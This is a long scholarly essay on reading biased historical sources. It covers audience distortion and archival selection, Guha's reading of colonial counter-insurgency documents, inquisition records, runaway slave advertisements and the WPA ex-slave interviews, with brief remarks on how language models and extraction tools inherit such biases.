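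People who build datasets from text have made a similar list. *Assessing socio-economic climate impacts from text data* (2026) distinguishes selection in what people write, what researchers retrieve and what researchers label. It warns against mistaking a change in reporting for a change in the world. For web text, retrieval includes the filters used to choose which pages to keep.

### Distortion and selection

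A simple formula brings together what people say and what survives. Let v(a) be the share of a group who voice a view before audience a, and w(a) the share of the recorded text that they produced before that audience, so that the w(a) add up to 1. If each statement counts once and the people on record are typical of the group, the share of the corpus that expresses the view is

C = Σ w(a) × v(a)

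The symbol Σ means multiplying the two numbers for each audience and adding the results. Suppose, using invented figures, that 60 per cent of a district's tenants think their rent is unjust and that they talk about it in only two settings.

| Audience | Share of all talk about rent | Share of recorded text, w(a) | Share who call the rent unjust, v(a) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The landlord's office | 10% | 90% | 5% |
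| Other tenants | 90% | 10% | 75% |

The corpus shows 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 75 = 12 per cent. A reader who took that figure at face value would think that about one tenant in eight had a grievance, when the true share is three in five.

**Distortion** is the difference between what people say to an audience and what they think. At the office, most aggrieved tenants keep quiet. Among themselves, some contented tenants complain to fit in, so the figure there is 75 per cent rather than 60. Even if someone had recorded every conversation about the rent, the corpus would show 0.1 × 5 + 0.9 × 75 = 68 per cent, which is 8 points too high.

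Selection accounts for the fall from 68 to 12 per cent. Most of the talk took place among tenants, but most of the text came from the office because it employed clerks. Distortion raised the figure by 8 points and selection lowered it by 56, giving a total error of 48 points. This division depends on taking all talk as the benchmark. The small figure for distortion combines two large errors in opposite directions, 55 points too low at the office and 15 too high among tenants.

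If tenants spoke their minds to everyone, v(a) would be 60 per cent in both settings, so it would not matter which audience had the clerks. Selection could still distort the record if the people recorded were unrepresentative. Suppose that a fifth of the tenants are well off and only 20 per cent of them resent the rent, against 70 per cent of the rest. The overall figure is still 60 per cent. If the well-off tenants produce half of the recorded statements, the corpus will show 45 per cent even though everyone spoke truthfully. To include this effect in the formula, one can give each combination of speaker and audience its own w and v.

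In Scott's tithe example, v was close to zero in front of the authorities and close to 100 per cent in front of Scott. A collection of public statements gives all the weight to what villagers said in front of the authorities, so C is zero. Some villagers may have exaggerated their anger to Scott, a sympathetic visitor, but the missing rice makes it unlikely that they invented it.

### Why more text of the same kind does not help

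The formula does not include the amount of text. With 100 statements chosen at random from the tenants' record, a researcher would estimate the share of complaints at 12 per cent, give or take about 6 points. With 10,000, the margin would fall below 1 point, but the estimate would still be about 12 per cent when the true figure is 60 per cent. Trouillot similarly objected to historians who hope to fill silences in the record simply by enlarging the body of evidence, though he also thought that neglected sources such as diaries were worth finding.

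*A Short Review of Ethical Challenges in Clinical Natural Language Processing* (2017) distinguishes sampling bias from reporting bias in medical notes. Sampling bias concerns which documents are in the corpus. Reporting bias is in the documents themselves, for example when someone distorts the account of a traffic injury to avoid legal trouble, so a larger corpus will not easily remove it.

People also leave things out of writing because they are obvious, without meaning to hide them. For example, they write "green banana" more often than "yellow banana" because bananas are usually yellow. Researchers have tested how scale affects language models' handling of this kind of omission. For *The World of an Octopus* (2021), Paik, Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues collected people's judgements of the colours of 521 common objects. They found that the language models of the time followed the inaccurate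 colours in text more closely than the colours people see. *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?* (2022) reported that the largest models had begun to overcome this bias.

The later result limits what we can learn from the formula. C is what a reader gets by counting statements. A capable reader can do better by inferring what the writers left out, but she needs clues from elsewhere. A text about ripening fruit may provide those clues for bananas, whereas the tenants' letters to the landlord may contain nothing that distinguishes a contented tenant from a frightened one.

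*Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics* (Kamath, Hessel and colleagues, 2026) studied image captions, whose writers seldom mention how many objects a picture contains or where they stand in relation to one another. It estimated that only 0.1 per cent of captions in one web collection really described a spatial relation. Making image-and-text models larger, or training them on more captions of this kind, did not by default teach them to count or to recognise spatial relations. However, giving caption writers different instructions for the same pictures elicited two to three times as many instances of counting and spatial description. The study is only an analogy for speech under domination, because caption writers have nothing to fear, but it does show that changing what people are asked to say can elicit information missing from even a large body of text.

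### What a correction would require

The most useful addition to a record is a note of who was listening. Suppose the tenants' archive holds 900 statements made in the office, of which 45 are complaints, and 100 made among tenants, of which 75 are complaints. A reader who knows where each statement was made can calculate that the rate of complaint was 5 per cent in the office and 75 per cent among tenants. If 90 per cent of all talk took place among tenants, weighting the two rates accordingly gives an overall rate of 68 per cent. This corrects for the selection as long as the archive holds some of the tenants' own talk. If it holds none, weighting cannot help, and a historian must look for new evidence or learn what she can from hostile sources.

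To remove the distortion, a researcher needs records of the same people, or comparable people, speaking to different audiences. If the same tenants complain far more often to one another than at the office, the audience must account for much of the difference. If different tenants speak to each audience, the comparison is fair only if the bolder ones did not seek out the safer listener. Assigning listeners at random would prevent that. Interviews in which former slaves spoke to different kinds of interviewer allow such a comparison with real figures.

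Such a comparison measures how far people adjust their speech, but it can't by itself show which version they believe. If nobody invents a grievance at the office or hides one from friends, the true share is between 5 and 75 per cent. A third setting with less pressure from either side, such as a list experiment, could narrow the range, as could evidence of what people did, such as the rice they failed to deliver.

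Suppose such evidence shows that 60 per cent of tenants are aggrieved. If 5 per cent complain at the office, then one aggrieved tenant in twelve complains there. In a neighbouring district where only the office letters survive and 3 per cent of tenants complain, a historian could estimate that 36 per cent are aggrieved, assuming that tenants there are equally willing to speak up and that contented ones never complain. But if a landlord is so harsh that nobody dares to complain, the letters will contain no complaints whether a tenth of his tenants resent the rent or all of them do.

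## Reading hostile sources for the people they describe

Where villagers left no complaints, a historian may still have the files of the officials who punished them. Reading against the grain means using such files to learn about the people in them, contrary to the officials' purpose in writing them. This can work because an official who wants to catch a rebel, convict a heretic or recover a slave needs some accurate information about that person. It can also go badly wrong, because the same official wants to justify what he is doing.

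According to Seminar's *The rumour of Maoism*, the Indian historian Ranajit Guha warned that folklore about peasant revolts can be elitist too. Many singers and balladeers came from upper-caste families that had fallen on hard times, and they distrusted revolts by lower castes or tribal peoples. Colonial police recorded the views of landlords and moneylenders, but Guha thought the rebels' will had still shaped what the police wrote.

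The government in Calcutta also had practical reasons to find out what rebels wanted. After a rising in 1831, its judicial authorities sought a full investigation of the causes so that they could understand the rebels' motives and prevent another rising. Guha quotes them in *Elementary Aspects of Peasant Insurgency in Colonial India*.

### Guha's three kinds of discourse

Guha edited the first six volumes of *Subaltern Studies*, a series on South Asian history that began in 1982. *The Prose of Counter-Insurgency*, Guha's essay in the second volume, criticised historians who explained revolts by listing hardships, as if peasants rebelled by reflex. Other writers had compared revolts to storms, earthquakes and epidemics. Guha answered that peasants risked everything by rebelling and seldom did so on impulse. The official files themselves record petitions, deputations and peaceful demonstrations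 that came before the violence, and peasants often consulted one another for weeks or months.

Guha's essay, which also appears in his Spanish collection *Las voces de la historia y otros estudios subalternos*, divides writing about peasant revolts into primary, secondary and tertiary discourse. Officials, and people close to them such as planters, missionaries and landlords, produced primary discourse for the government's use during a revolt or just after it. Rebels' own statements sometimes survive there because officials enclosed them with their reports. Secondary discourse consists of later memoirs and histories, mostly by administrators writing for the public. Tertiary discourse is the work of historians further removed from the events, including nationalists and socialists.

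One of Guha's examples of primary discourse is a letter that Colonel William Casement, a military secretary in Calcutta, wrote on 10 November 1831. Casement told the army that fanatical insurgents were committing atrocities against the inhabitants of part of Barasat, a district near Calcutta, and had driven back the force the local civil authority had gathered. He passed on an order to send a battalion of infantry with artillery. The insurgents were Muslim peasants led by a preacher called Titu Mir.

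Guha first separated the words that report events from those that comment on them. That a local force had failed and that troops were to march is report, while "fanatical" is comment. He then wrote the reported events as a sequence, using C for the whole letter:

C = (a₁ + a₂) + a″ + b′ + (b₁ + b₂ + b₃)

Here a₁ is the atrocities, a₂ the defiance of authority and a″ the arrival of the news in Calcutta. The decision to send troops is b′, and the last three terms are the orders to the infantry, the artillery and the local magistrate. Guha next asked what Casement could have put at each point instead. Titu Mir had preached peacefully before a₁, which the authorities knew about and ignored. His followers' attempts to obtain redress by petition and deputation lay behind a₂. Casement's sequence begins with the violence, so it leaves out the peasants' reasons for it.

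Finally, Guha set each comment beside its opposite. He took some of these from Casement and some from a letter about a later rising by the Santals, an indigenous people of eastern India.

| The official's term | Guha's inversion |
|---|---|
| Insurgents | Peasants |
| Fanatic | Islamic puritan |
| Atrocities against the inhabitants | Resistance to oppression |
| Defying the authority of the state | Revolt against the landlords |
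| Disturbing the public peace | Struggle for a better order |
| One of their gods will reign as king | Santal self-rule |

The right-hand column is a set of hypotheses, and replacing one word with its opposite doesn't prove any of them. Guha had better grounds for some than for others. The earlier petitions support the idea that the peasants had grievances they wanted settled. "Resistance to oppression" is more doubtful as a translation of "atrocities", because rebels sometimes attack people as poor as themselves. During the Hsaya San rebellion in Burma in the early 1930s, for example, rebels attacked the villages of Chin peasants.

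Casement's plainest statement, that the peasants had beaten the local force, may be his most useful, since it was an embarrassing admission for the government. But he was also asking for a battalion, which gave him a reason to make the danger sound serious.

### What happens to the Santals' god

The Santal letter is harder to invert. On 7 July 1855 W. C. Taylor, a railway employee, warned a colleague that four or five thousand armed Santals had gathered about eight miles away. He had heard that one of their gods had taken bodily form and intended to rule that part of India, and that the god had ordered them to kill all Europeans and influential Indians. Taylor asked for soldiers because he expected the Santals to attack his station first.

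The writer was frightened and repeating rumours, so his headcount and his claim of a plan to kill every European are weak evidence. His report about the god is stronger, since he had little to gain by inventing it and other accounts describe something similar. According to an account in Scroll.in, the leaders of the rising, the brothers Sidhu and Kanhu, told other Santals that a great spirit called Thakur Bonga had appeared to them repeatedly.

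Guha turned this god into "self-rule", a term from modern politics. The historian Dipesh Chakrabarty pointed out the difficulty in *Provincializing Europe* (2000). Guha wanted to restore credit for the revolt to the rebels, but the Santal leaders said it was their god's doing. A historian need not believe the leaders, but one who leaves out the god describes a rising they would not have recognised.

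### Later writers and friendlier ones

Guha argued that administrators did not become neutral with time. In an 1858 letter to his superiors, Mark Thornhill, who was the magistrate of Mathura in northern India during the rebellion of 1857, covered 14 May 1857 in 57 words. He reported that mutineers were approaching, that other Europeans had confirmed the news, and that the women and non-combatants had left for Agra. In his 1884 memoir, he described the same day only after three pages about the preceding months, with details of his income, servants, silver and cashmere shawls, so the reader sees the rebels as people about to destroy all this.

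Administrators who wrote about revolts they had not witnessed still depended on official files. In 1874, J. C. Price wrote a history of a rebellion that took place in 1799. Nearly a fifth of his account of that year's events is direct quotation from official documents, and Guha found the rest almost indistinguishable from them. Price remarked that he and his colleagues would have found hunting a rebel better sport than hunting a bear.

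W. W. Hunter's account of the Santal rising, published in the 1860s, was much more sympathetic. He devoted two-thirds of his chapter on it to the Santals' way of life and contrasted their honesty with the greed of Hindu traders and landlords. Only 7 per cent of the chapter narrates the rising itself. Readers of such a sympathetic account may learn more about the Santals' grievances than about what they decided to do about them.

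In tertiary discourse, historians on the left often reverse the official vocabulary, according to notes on Guha's work hosted by IIT Kanpur. Guha didn't think this was enough. A nationalist may treat the peasants of 1831 as forerunners of Gandhi, and a socialist may treat them as forerunners of the party. Either way, the peasants have only a minor part in someone else's history. Guha held all these schools equally responsible for leaving out the rebels' own understanding of what they were doing.

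Leaders of a revolt can do the same to their followers. Communists led an armed rising in Telangana, in southern India, between 1946 and 1951, and P. Sundarayya, one of the leaders, later wrote its history. He praised the women who took part for their courage and sacrifice. When Vasantha Kannabiran and K. Lalita interviewed some of these women many years later, the women described their disappointment. The leaders had promised to emancipate women but put this off, citing party discipline or the opinion of the majority. Although Sundarayya was on the women's side, his book needed the kind of reading that Guha gave to Casement's letter.

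### Answers the inquisitor did not expect

Court records contain questions as well as answers, so a historian can sometimes see whether an idea came from the court or from the accused. The Italian historian Carlo Ginzburg used this in his study of the *benandanti* ("those who go doing good"), whom the Inquisition investigated in Friuli, in north-eastern Italy. In a text published by the Balzan Foundation (2022), he recalled that the inquisitors repeatedly asked what the word meant.

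The accused explained that they had to fight witches in spirit four times a year because they had been born in the caul, a piece of the membrane that surrounds a baby in the womb. According to *The Night Battles*, a London Review of Books review of Ginzburg's study, they believed that the soul left the body behind as if dead, and that it could never return if anyone turned the body over or looked at it for too long.

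In the inquisitors' theory of witchcraft, people who travelled at night to secret gatherings served the devil. The early testimony from Friuli described people who travelled at night to fight the witches. This did not fit the theory, and the inquisitors did not even know what such people were called, so they are very unlikely to have suggested the idea. The testimony is therefore good evidence of a local belief, though it can't show how many people in Friuli shared it.

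The trials ran from 1575 to 1676, and the testimony changed during that century. Wesche Lira, in *Carlos Ginzburg's Historiographic Battle*, describes how the inquisitors forced the defendants' beliefs to fit their own scheme. Later defendants confessed to attending the witches' sabbath, much as the inquisitors had expected. Those confessions match the questions, so they reveal much less about what the defendants believed beforehand. Some defendants may have learned the doctrine from the court and come to believe it.

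A refusal can also be informative. In "The Inquisitor as Anthropologist", Ginzburg compared inquisitors with anthropologists because both question people whose ideas they don't share and write down the replies. The essay also discusses Chiara Signorini, an Italian woman whom a Dominican friar, Bartolomeo Spina, questioned under psychological and physical pressure. She gave way on other points, perhaps only because of the pressure, but in spite of it she would not say she had been to the sabbath. However, she may have refused because she knew this confession was the most dangerous, so her refusal does not show that she had never heard of the sabbath.

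Ginzburg's best-known case, from *The Cheese and the Worms* (1976), is that of the miller Domenico Scandella, called Menocchio. Menocchio thought the world had formed out of chaos as cheese forms from milk, and that angels had appeared in it like worms, God among them. In the Los Angeles Times interview *He Prefers Commoners to Kings*, Ginzburg said a parish priest denounced the miller after a quarrel. Most defendants tried to say as little as possible, but Menocchio talked at length and tried to persuade the inquisitors that he was right.

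Ginzburg compared what Menocchio, a miller, told the court with the books he was known to have read. Menocchio often drew conclusions from them that their authors had not intended, and Ginzburg attributed these to an older oral culture among peasants. This attribution is less well supported than the comparison. The trial shows that Menocchio did not get his cosmology from his judges, and the books show that he did not simply copy it, but neither is evidence that he got it from other peasants. Ginzburg himself called Menocchio isolated and said he had never found a real audience in his village, so Menocchio may have invented a good deal of his cosmology.

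### Rosaldo's objection

Some historians have written about trial records as if they could hear the defendants speaking. *Becoming Ethnographic* gives several examples, including Emmanuel Le Roy Ladurie's "direct testimony" and Georges Duby's "sound of the authentic female voice".

Le Roy Ladurie's *Montaillou* (1975) describes a village in the Pyrenees in the early fourteenth century, down to its houses, shepherds and love affairs. Most of the detail comes from the inquisition register of Jacques Fournier, a bishop who was hunting Cathar heretics and later became pope. In "From the Door of His Tent" (1986), the anthropologist Renato Rosaldo objected that Le Roy Ladurie acknowledges the inquisitor at the start of the book and then largely forgets him. Fournier could imprison the villagers or have them killed, yet Le Roy Ladurie treats their answers much as an anthropologist might treat conversations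 with willing informants. Rosaldo thought anthropologists had done something similar when they worked among people under colonial rule.

The objection is right, but it affects *Montaillou*'s account of what the villagers thought of one another more than its account of herding. A villager who told Fournier how shepherds moved their flocks usually had little reason to lie. When he told Fournier which neighbours had sheltered a heretic, he might be protecting a friend, ruining an enemy or saving himself. Fournier's scribes also translated the villagers' answers from Occitan into Latin, so even a truthful answer is recorded in someone else's words.

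### Advertisements for runaway slaves

Slave owners in the Americas paid newspapers to print descriptions of people who had escaped. A description was useful only if a stranger could recognise the person from it, so owners had an unusual motive to be accurate. In September 1769 Thomas Jefferson advertised in the *Virginia Gazette* for a man called Sandy, whom he described as about 35, rather short and heavy, and a shoemaker who worked mainly with his left hand. Sandy had taken a horse and his tools, and Jefferson expected him to look for work in his trade.

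Jefferson also called Sandy knavish, and insolent when drunk. A stranger could hardly recognise him by these remarks, and they made his owner look like the injured party. Still, an owner who called a man artful was perhaps warning readers that he could talk his way past them, and a historian can check whether other evidence shows him doing so.

Slave owners who advertised for runaways sometimes published facts that damaged their own cause. They mentioned brands, missing fingers and scars from whipping because such marks made a person easy to identify. In *American Slavery As It Is* (1839), the abolitionist Theodore Weld reprinted many of these notices to show how brutal slavery was. The owners could not easily deny descriptions they had paid to publish.

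We can compare the owner's notice for Ona Judge with her own account. George and Martha Washington held Judge in slavery as a maid, and in May 1796 she left the president's house in Philadelphia. The Washingtons' steward advertised for her as Oney Judge, described her freckles and bushy black hair, and warned ships' captains that she might try to escape by sea. He added that there had been "no provocation" for her to leave.

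Judge did leave by sea, and she lived in New Hampshire for the rest of her life. In the 1840s she told interviewers that she had learned she was to become the property of Martha Washington's granddaughter, and that friends among Philadelphia's black residents had taken her belongings out of the house in advance. The steward guessed correctly that she had left by ship, which he needed to know to get her back, but he either didn't know what had provoked her to leave or knew and kept quiet. The interviews appeared in antislavery newspapers, which had their own interest in her story, but her reason for leaving is specific and plausible.

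Freedom on the Move, a database based at Cornell University, collects runaway advertisements from North American newspapers. Volunteers transcribe them and record details such as age, clothing and skills. A large collection can reveal patterns that no single owner set out to describe, such as which trades runaways practised or where owners thought they would go. But people who slipped off briefly to see a husband or a mother are probably under-represented, because an owner had little reason to pay for a notice if he expected the person back within days.

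### When an inference is strong

In cases like these, a reader can ask how much more often an author would write something if it were true than if it were false. Suppose, with invented figures, that one runaway in ten has a scar on the left hand. Owners mention the scar for half the runaways who have one and wrongly report it for 1 per cent of those who don't. A mention is then 50 times as likely if the scar is real, so it raises the odds that the runaway has one from 1:9 to 50:9, a probability of about 85 per cent.

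Suppose that half of all runaways left without any particular provocation, and that owners claim this in 30 per cent of notices when it is true and 25 per cent when it is false. The claim is only 1.2 times as likely when it is true, so it raises the probability that there was no provocation from 50 to about 55 per cent. A historian should therefore treat the statement about provocation very differently from the statement about the scar, even when both appear in the same advertisement.

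The same reasoning explains why an unexpected answer is valuable. If an inquisitor's questions would have led almost anyone to confess to devil-worship, the confession has a ratio close to 1. An answer that the inquisitor did not understand has a much higher ratio.

Independent sources strengthen an inference because their ratios multiply. If an equally reliable jailer who had not seen the owner's notice also recorded the scar, the odds would rise to 2,500 to 9, a probability of more than 99 per cent. If he had copied it from the notice, the odds would stay at 50 to 9. Price's history repeats much of what the officials of 1799 had written, so his book and their letters together count as little more than one source.

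An inference becomes projection when nothing the author might have written could count against it. Lukes's objection to Scott applies here, since a historian who reads every respectful statement as disguised resistance would reach the same conclusion from any file. She can guard against this by deciding in advance what kind of answer would change her mind.

### People whom the record barely describes

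The literary theorist Gayatri Chakravorty Spivak doubted that careful reading could always recover a subordinate person's view. *Can the Subaltern Speak?* discusses the British ban on *sati*, the burning of widows on their husbands' funeral pyres. British officials claimed to be saving the women, and Indian defenders of the custom claimed that the women wanted to die. A reader who inverts one side's vocabulary arrives at the other side's claim, and both claims leave out the women's own views.

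Spivak's other example is Bhubaneswari Bhaduri, a young woman who hanged herself in Calcutta in 1926. Spivak argued that Bhaduri had waited until she was menstruating to rule out an illicit pregnancy, which people would probably suspect. Years later it emerged that she had belonged to an armed group fighting for independence and had been unable to carry out an assassination. Her relatives still explained her death by a love affair. Spivak concluded that the subaltern cannot speak, by which she meant that a subaltern person may try to communicate and find nobody able to understand. Bhaduri was an educated middle-class woman, so she is an odd example for a claim about the poorest, but her case does show that the problem can lie with the listeners even when somebody has left a message.

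The historian Saidiya Hartman worked from a thinner record in "Venus in Two Acts" (2008). Two girls died on the slave ship *Recovery*, and a London court tried its captain, John Kimber, in 1792. The legal papers contain little about one of the girls except her name, Venus, and her death. Hartman considered writing a scene in which the girls comforted each other, but nothing in the record supported it. She proposed "critical fabulation", in which a writer rearranges the surviving facts and imagines what might have happened, while making the limits of the archive plain. This can show readers what is missing, but the imagined parts are not evidence of what Venus thought or wanted.

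Marisa Fuentes worked with similarly small fragments in *Dispossessed Lives* (2016), a study of enslaved women in Bridgetown, Barbados. She began one chapter with a runaway advertisement in which the owner of a woman called Jane listed the scars and brand on her body. Fuentes used other records to reconstruct the streets and places of punishment that a fugitive in the town would have had to pass. This gives a good idea of the dangers Jane faced, but not of what she hoped for, and Fuentes warned against treating every such woman as a heroine of resistance. She also noted that a historian who repeats the owner's description puts the injured body on display again.

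The anthropologist Ann Laura Stoler thought that scholars often turned to reading against the grain too soon. In *Along the Archival Grain* (2009), a study of the Dutch colonial archives on Indonesia, she recommended first finding out how officials classified people, what they worried about and what they were unsure of. Officials often disagreed, so a historian can't assume there was a single official view to invert. After attackers killed a planter's family in Sumatra in 1876, the local official Frans Carl Valck drew attention to the planters' abuse of their workers, which other Europeans did not want to hear about. Stoler's approach reveals more about the rulers than about the workers, but it helps a historian judge which of an official's statements were routine and which were risky to make.

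### Machines as readers

Computer scientists have begun to extract information from runaway advertisements automatically. In "Multilingual Event Extraction from Historical Newspaper Adverts" (2023), Nadav Borenstein, Natália da Silva Perez and Isabelle Augenstein worked with notices in English, French and Dutch. Their program receives a notice and a question, such as what reward the owner offers, and marks the words that answer it. This worked surprisingly well with few labelled examples, but it was difficult to transfer what the program had learned from one language to another.

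A program can extract descriptions from a source perfectly and still repeat the owner's opinion. If it copies "left-handed" into one database column and "knavish" into another, both entries are accurate copies, but only the first is a fairly safe fact about Sandy. A database can reduce the problem by recording who made each statement and whether that person had a reason to make it.

A language model that extracts information accurately from a hostile file may therefore still repeat the official view of the people it describes. To test this, researchers could give a model Casement's letter alone and then together with the peasants' earlier petitions, and ask each time what the peasants wanted. Given only the letter, the model should attribute the word "fanatical" to Casement and describe the peasants' motive as unclear. Once it has the petitions, it should describe the grievances in them.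 If it called the peasants freedom fighters based on the letter alone, it would avoid Casement's vocabulary but make the mistake that Guha found in nationalist histories.

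## How the interviewer changed the testimony of former slaves

Between 1936 and 1938, interviewers from the Federal Writers' Project asked more than 2,000 former slaves about their lives. The project was a United States government program that gave jobs to unemployed writers, teachers and journalists during the Depression. Most of the interviewers were white southerners but some were black, and historians know the race of enough of them to compare what former slaves told each group. This makes the interviews the best-measured case of how subordinate people adjust their testimony to the person asking.

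The interviewers mostly chose people who were easy to reach. According to the Library of Congress' *The Limitations of the Slave Narrative Collection*, they spoke to less than 2 per cent of the surviving former slaves, and the project's staff never discussed sampling in their extensive correspondence. Most of the informants lived in cities, near the project's offices, although most black people over 85 lived in the countryside. Interviewers produced nearly 700 interviews in Arkansas but only three in Kansas. Most informants had been children or adolescents when slavery ended, more than seventy years earlier.

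Former slaves also had reasons to please a white visitor. They lived under Jim Crow, the system of segregation that white southerners enforced by law and violence. Most were very poor, and some mistook the interviewer for an official who might help them. Many hoped for a pension, according to *I ain't tellin' white folks nuthin* (Kambhampati, 2018), a Yale undergraduate thesis in statistics. Its title comes from Israel Massie, a former slave in Virginia, who explained that he was "skeer'd to make enemies". Some interviewers came from families that had owned slaves. Slate's *Is the Greatest Collection of Slave Narratives Tainted by Racism?* (2016) reports that the historian Catherine Stewart found several interviewers belonged to the United Daughters of the Confederacy, which promoted a flattering memory of the slaveholding South.

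Black interviewers were scarce because state directors avoided hiring them. According to Early's *A Quest for the Truth* (2023), they made up about 3 per cent of the project's staff in 1938, or 140 out of 4,500. The national director, Henry Alsberg, set quotas, but some southern directors said they had already filled their posts with white workers or could not afford segregated offices. When budgets shrank, they often dismissed black workers first.

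### Two interviews with Susan Hamlin

Susan Hamlin (also recorded as Hamilton) gave two interviews in Charleston, South Carolina. One was to Jessie Butler, a white woman, whose account is in History Matters' *Interview with Ex-Slave*. Hamlin assumed Butler came from the welfare office, which had helped her until it closed, and Butler let her think so. Hamlin recalled that her owner, Edward Fuller, had kept the seven dollars a month she earned by minding another family's children. Butler asked whether that wasn't fair, since he fed and clothed her, and Hamlin agreed. She called Fuller a good man and said the slave children had screamed and cried when he died. When Butler asked whether black people would have been better off in Africa, Hamlin answered that God had sent white people to teach them religion.

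Augustus Ladson, a black man whom Hamlin called "son", conducted the other interview. In History Matters' *Ex-Slave 101 Years of Age*, she described a laundress called Clory, who threw her mistress out of the laundry and was brutally whipped for it. Butler's account contains nothing about Clory.

The two interviews agree on much of the rest. In both, Fuller is the president of a bank and hires out many of his slaves, the old house with its cisterns still stands on St Philip Street, and Hamlin's mother has three boys and three girls. The interviews differ most on what white people did to slaves and whether it was right, the subjects on which a white woman from the welfare office might take offence.

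Even to Butler, Hamlin spoke of slavery's harms. She said that masters sometimes sold babies, usually while the mother was away, and that the mothers screamed when they found out. She said Fuller had never done this. In its teaching notes beside the interview, History Matters asks how she could know in such detail what a master said and did on these occasions. She may have seen such a sale in another household, or she may have been protecting Fuller's name.

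Hamlin also complained to Butler about a man who had come a month earlier, said he was from the government and given her a dime. He had kept asking whether white people hadn't done this or that, and she wasn't going to let anybody "lie on" Fuller. If the man was Ladson, his questions may have led her in one direction and Butler's in the other. The two interviews show that she suited her account to her listener, but not which account was closer to her own opinion.

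### What Escott and Lantz found

The historian Paul Escott looked for the same difference in the collection as a whole. For *Slavery Remembered* (1979), he classified each interview by hand on 81 variables, including the informant's occupation and attitude to the master. He also used interviews that researchers at Fisk University, a black university in Nashville, had recorded a few years before those in the collection. Of the informants who spoke to white interviewers, 72 per cent rated their food under slavery as good, against 46 per cent of those who spoke to black interviewers. In the first group, 26 per cent expressed an unfavourable attitude towards their former master, against 39 per cent in the second.

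Kambhampati notes that Escott ran no significance tests, but gaps this large are unlikely to be due to chance. Even if only 1,000 people in the first group and 200 in the second had said enough about their masters to be classified, the 13-point gap would be more than three times its standard error. More seriously, nobody assigned the interviewers at random. Black interviewers worked mainly in a few states, and the Fisk team had its own questions, so some of the difference may come from who the informants were and what the interviewers asked them.

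Herman Lantz studied family life in the same kind of interviews and found no evidence that the interviewer's race affected the overall reporting of family relationships. The Library of Congress concludes from this that distortion depends on the question. An informant could say how many children her mother had without judging any white person, and Hamlin gave both interviewers the same number. Historians can therefore use interviews by white southerners with some confidence to study who lived with whom, but with much less to study whether people resented their owners.

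### What pooling the interviews would show

Escott's figures can supply real values for v(a) in the formula for distortion and selection, which adds up the share of people who voice a view to each audience, weighted by that audience's share of the record. Kambhampati's thesis can supply the weights, w(a). He collected 1,463 interviews for which he could establish the interviewer's race, and white interviewers had conducted 1,177 of them, or 80.4 per cent. The share of unfavourable attitudes in the pooled record would then be

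C = 0.804 × 26 + 0.196 × 39 = 28.5 per cent

This is only an illustration, because it combines two samples that overlap but are not the same. More interviews with the same mix of interviewers would not change the estimate. Even if the project had interviewed every surviving former slave, more than 100,000 people, the estimate could still have been about 28.5 per cent if four-fifths of them had spoken to white interviewers.

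39 per cent is not the true figure either. Informants may have been careful with black interviewers too, since these interviewers worked for the same government and answered to white editors. Others may have exaggerated their grievances to please a black visitor. People who had been small children on a plantation may have known less of their owner's cruelty than their parents did. A former slave's attitude to his master could also differ from his attitude to slavery. Martin Jackson, a former slave in Texas, said he held no grudges himself but that the life of the average slave had been full of cruel suffering.

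In 1998 the North Carolina branch of the NAACP, a civil rights organisation, challenged a community college course taught by members of the Sons of Confederate Veterans. According to the Library of Congress, the teachers had concluded from these interviews that "70 percent of slaves were satisfied with their lives in captivity". In the pooled interviews, 28.5 per cent of former slaves criticised their masters, which leaves 71.5 per cent who did not. That is close to the teachers' number, though they may have reached it in another way. But the absence of criticism in an interview does not show that a person was satisfied. White interviewers conducted all 177 of the North Carolina interviews that Kambhampati could use.

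In *Memories of Enslavement and the North Carolina WPA Ex-Slave Narrative Collection*, Huneycutt (2024) defends the North Carolina interviews by arguing that old people can remember their own lives reliably, and checks some of the accounts against plantation records. This is a good answer to historians who thought the informants were too old to remember, but informants with excellent memories could still choose not to tell a white stranger what they remembered.

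### What white interviewers heard anyway

White interviewers did record a good deal of violence, sometimes in accounts that did not blame the owner. Ben Horry of South Carolina told Genevieve Chandler, a white interviewer, that an overseer had strapped his mother down in a barn and given her 25 to 50 lashes while he and his father stood by, unable to help. The overseer was black, and Horry said the owner would have stopped the whipping if he had known. Horry also told Chandler how his father used to steal rice from the owner's barn, husk it at night in a hollow stump in the woods and sell it to buy liquor. The text is in the South Carolina volume hosted by Project Gutenberg, along with Chandler's remark that Horry "needs desperately a Massa" to help him keep his land.

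Adella Dixon, a black interviewer in Georgia, heard a different story about an overseer. Berry Clay told her that his father, whose job was to punish his fellow slaves, took them into the woods and beat a log while they stood beside it and cried out. They were staging the beatings for their owner, and Clay might have been less willing to explain this to a white interviewer.

Other informants seem to have hidden criticism inside praise. James Bolton told a white interviewer in Georgia that his owner never let an overseer whip anyone and never drew blood, but "sho' could burn 'em up with that lash". Stewart, whose book Slate describes, reads this as a plain statement about violence that Bolton disguised with flattery and stereotype. Even if Bolton intended no irony, he still told the interviewer about the lash. Josephine Anderson of Florida told a white interviewer a ghost story about a silent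 white man who walked beside her until she asked him to leave. Stewart interprets the story as a comment on the interviewer's visit. That reading is much less certain, because interviewers had instructions to collect ghost stories and Anderson may simply have been telling one.

Some former slaves gave black and white interviewers the same account. Henrietta King of Virginia told Roscoe Lewis, a black professor who led the state's black interviewers, that her mistress had punished her for taking candy when she was eight or nine. The mistress held King's head under a rocking chair while whipping her, which crushed her jaw and disfigured her for life. Eudora Ramsay Richardson, the white state director, thought this was a gross exaggeration and visited King to check. King repeated the story to her almost word for word. Richardson still doubted Lewis's judgement, and later had white staff check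 everything the state's black interviewers wrote.

### Editing and invented spelling

Interviewers wrote up their conversations with former slaves from memory and field notes, and state and national editors then revised these accounts. The historian George Rawick compared early drafts of Texas interviews with the versions that the state office sent to Washington. According to the Library of Congress's summary of his findings, most of the material missing from the versions sent to Washington "did not conform to the prevailing white notions of proper race relations".

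Cuts like these could produce a difference between interviewers even if informants said the same things to all of them. Suppose that 39 per cent of informants criticised their masters, whether the interviewer was white or black, but that white interviewers and their editors left out the criticism in a third of those cases. Criticism would then appear in 26 per cent of the white interviewers' records, which is the figure Escott counted. Nobody knows how common such omissions were. The gap Escott found therefore reflects the combined effect of what people said, what the interviewer wrote down and what the editor kept, and historians can separate the three only where earlier drafts survive.

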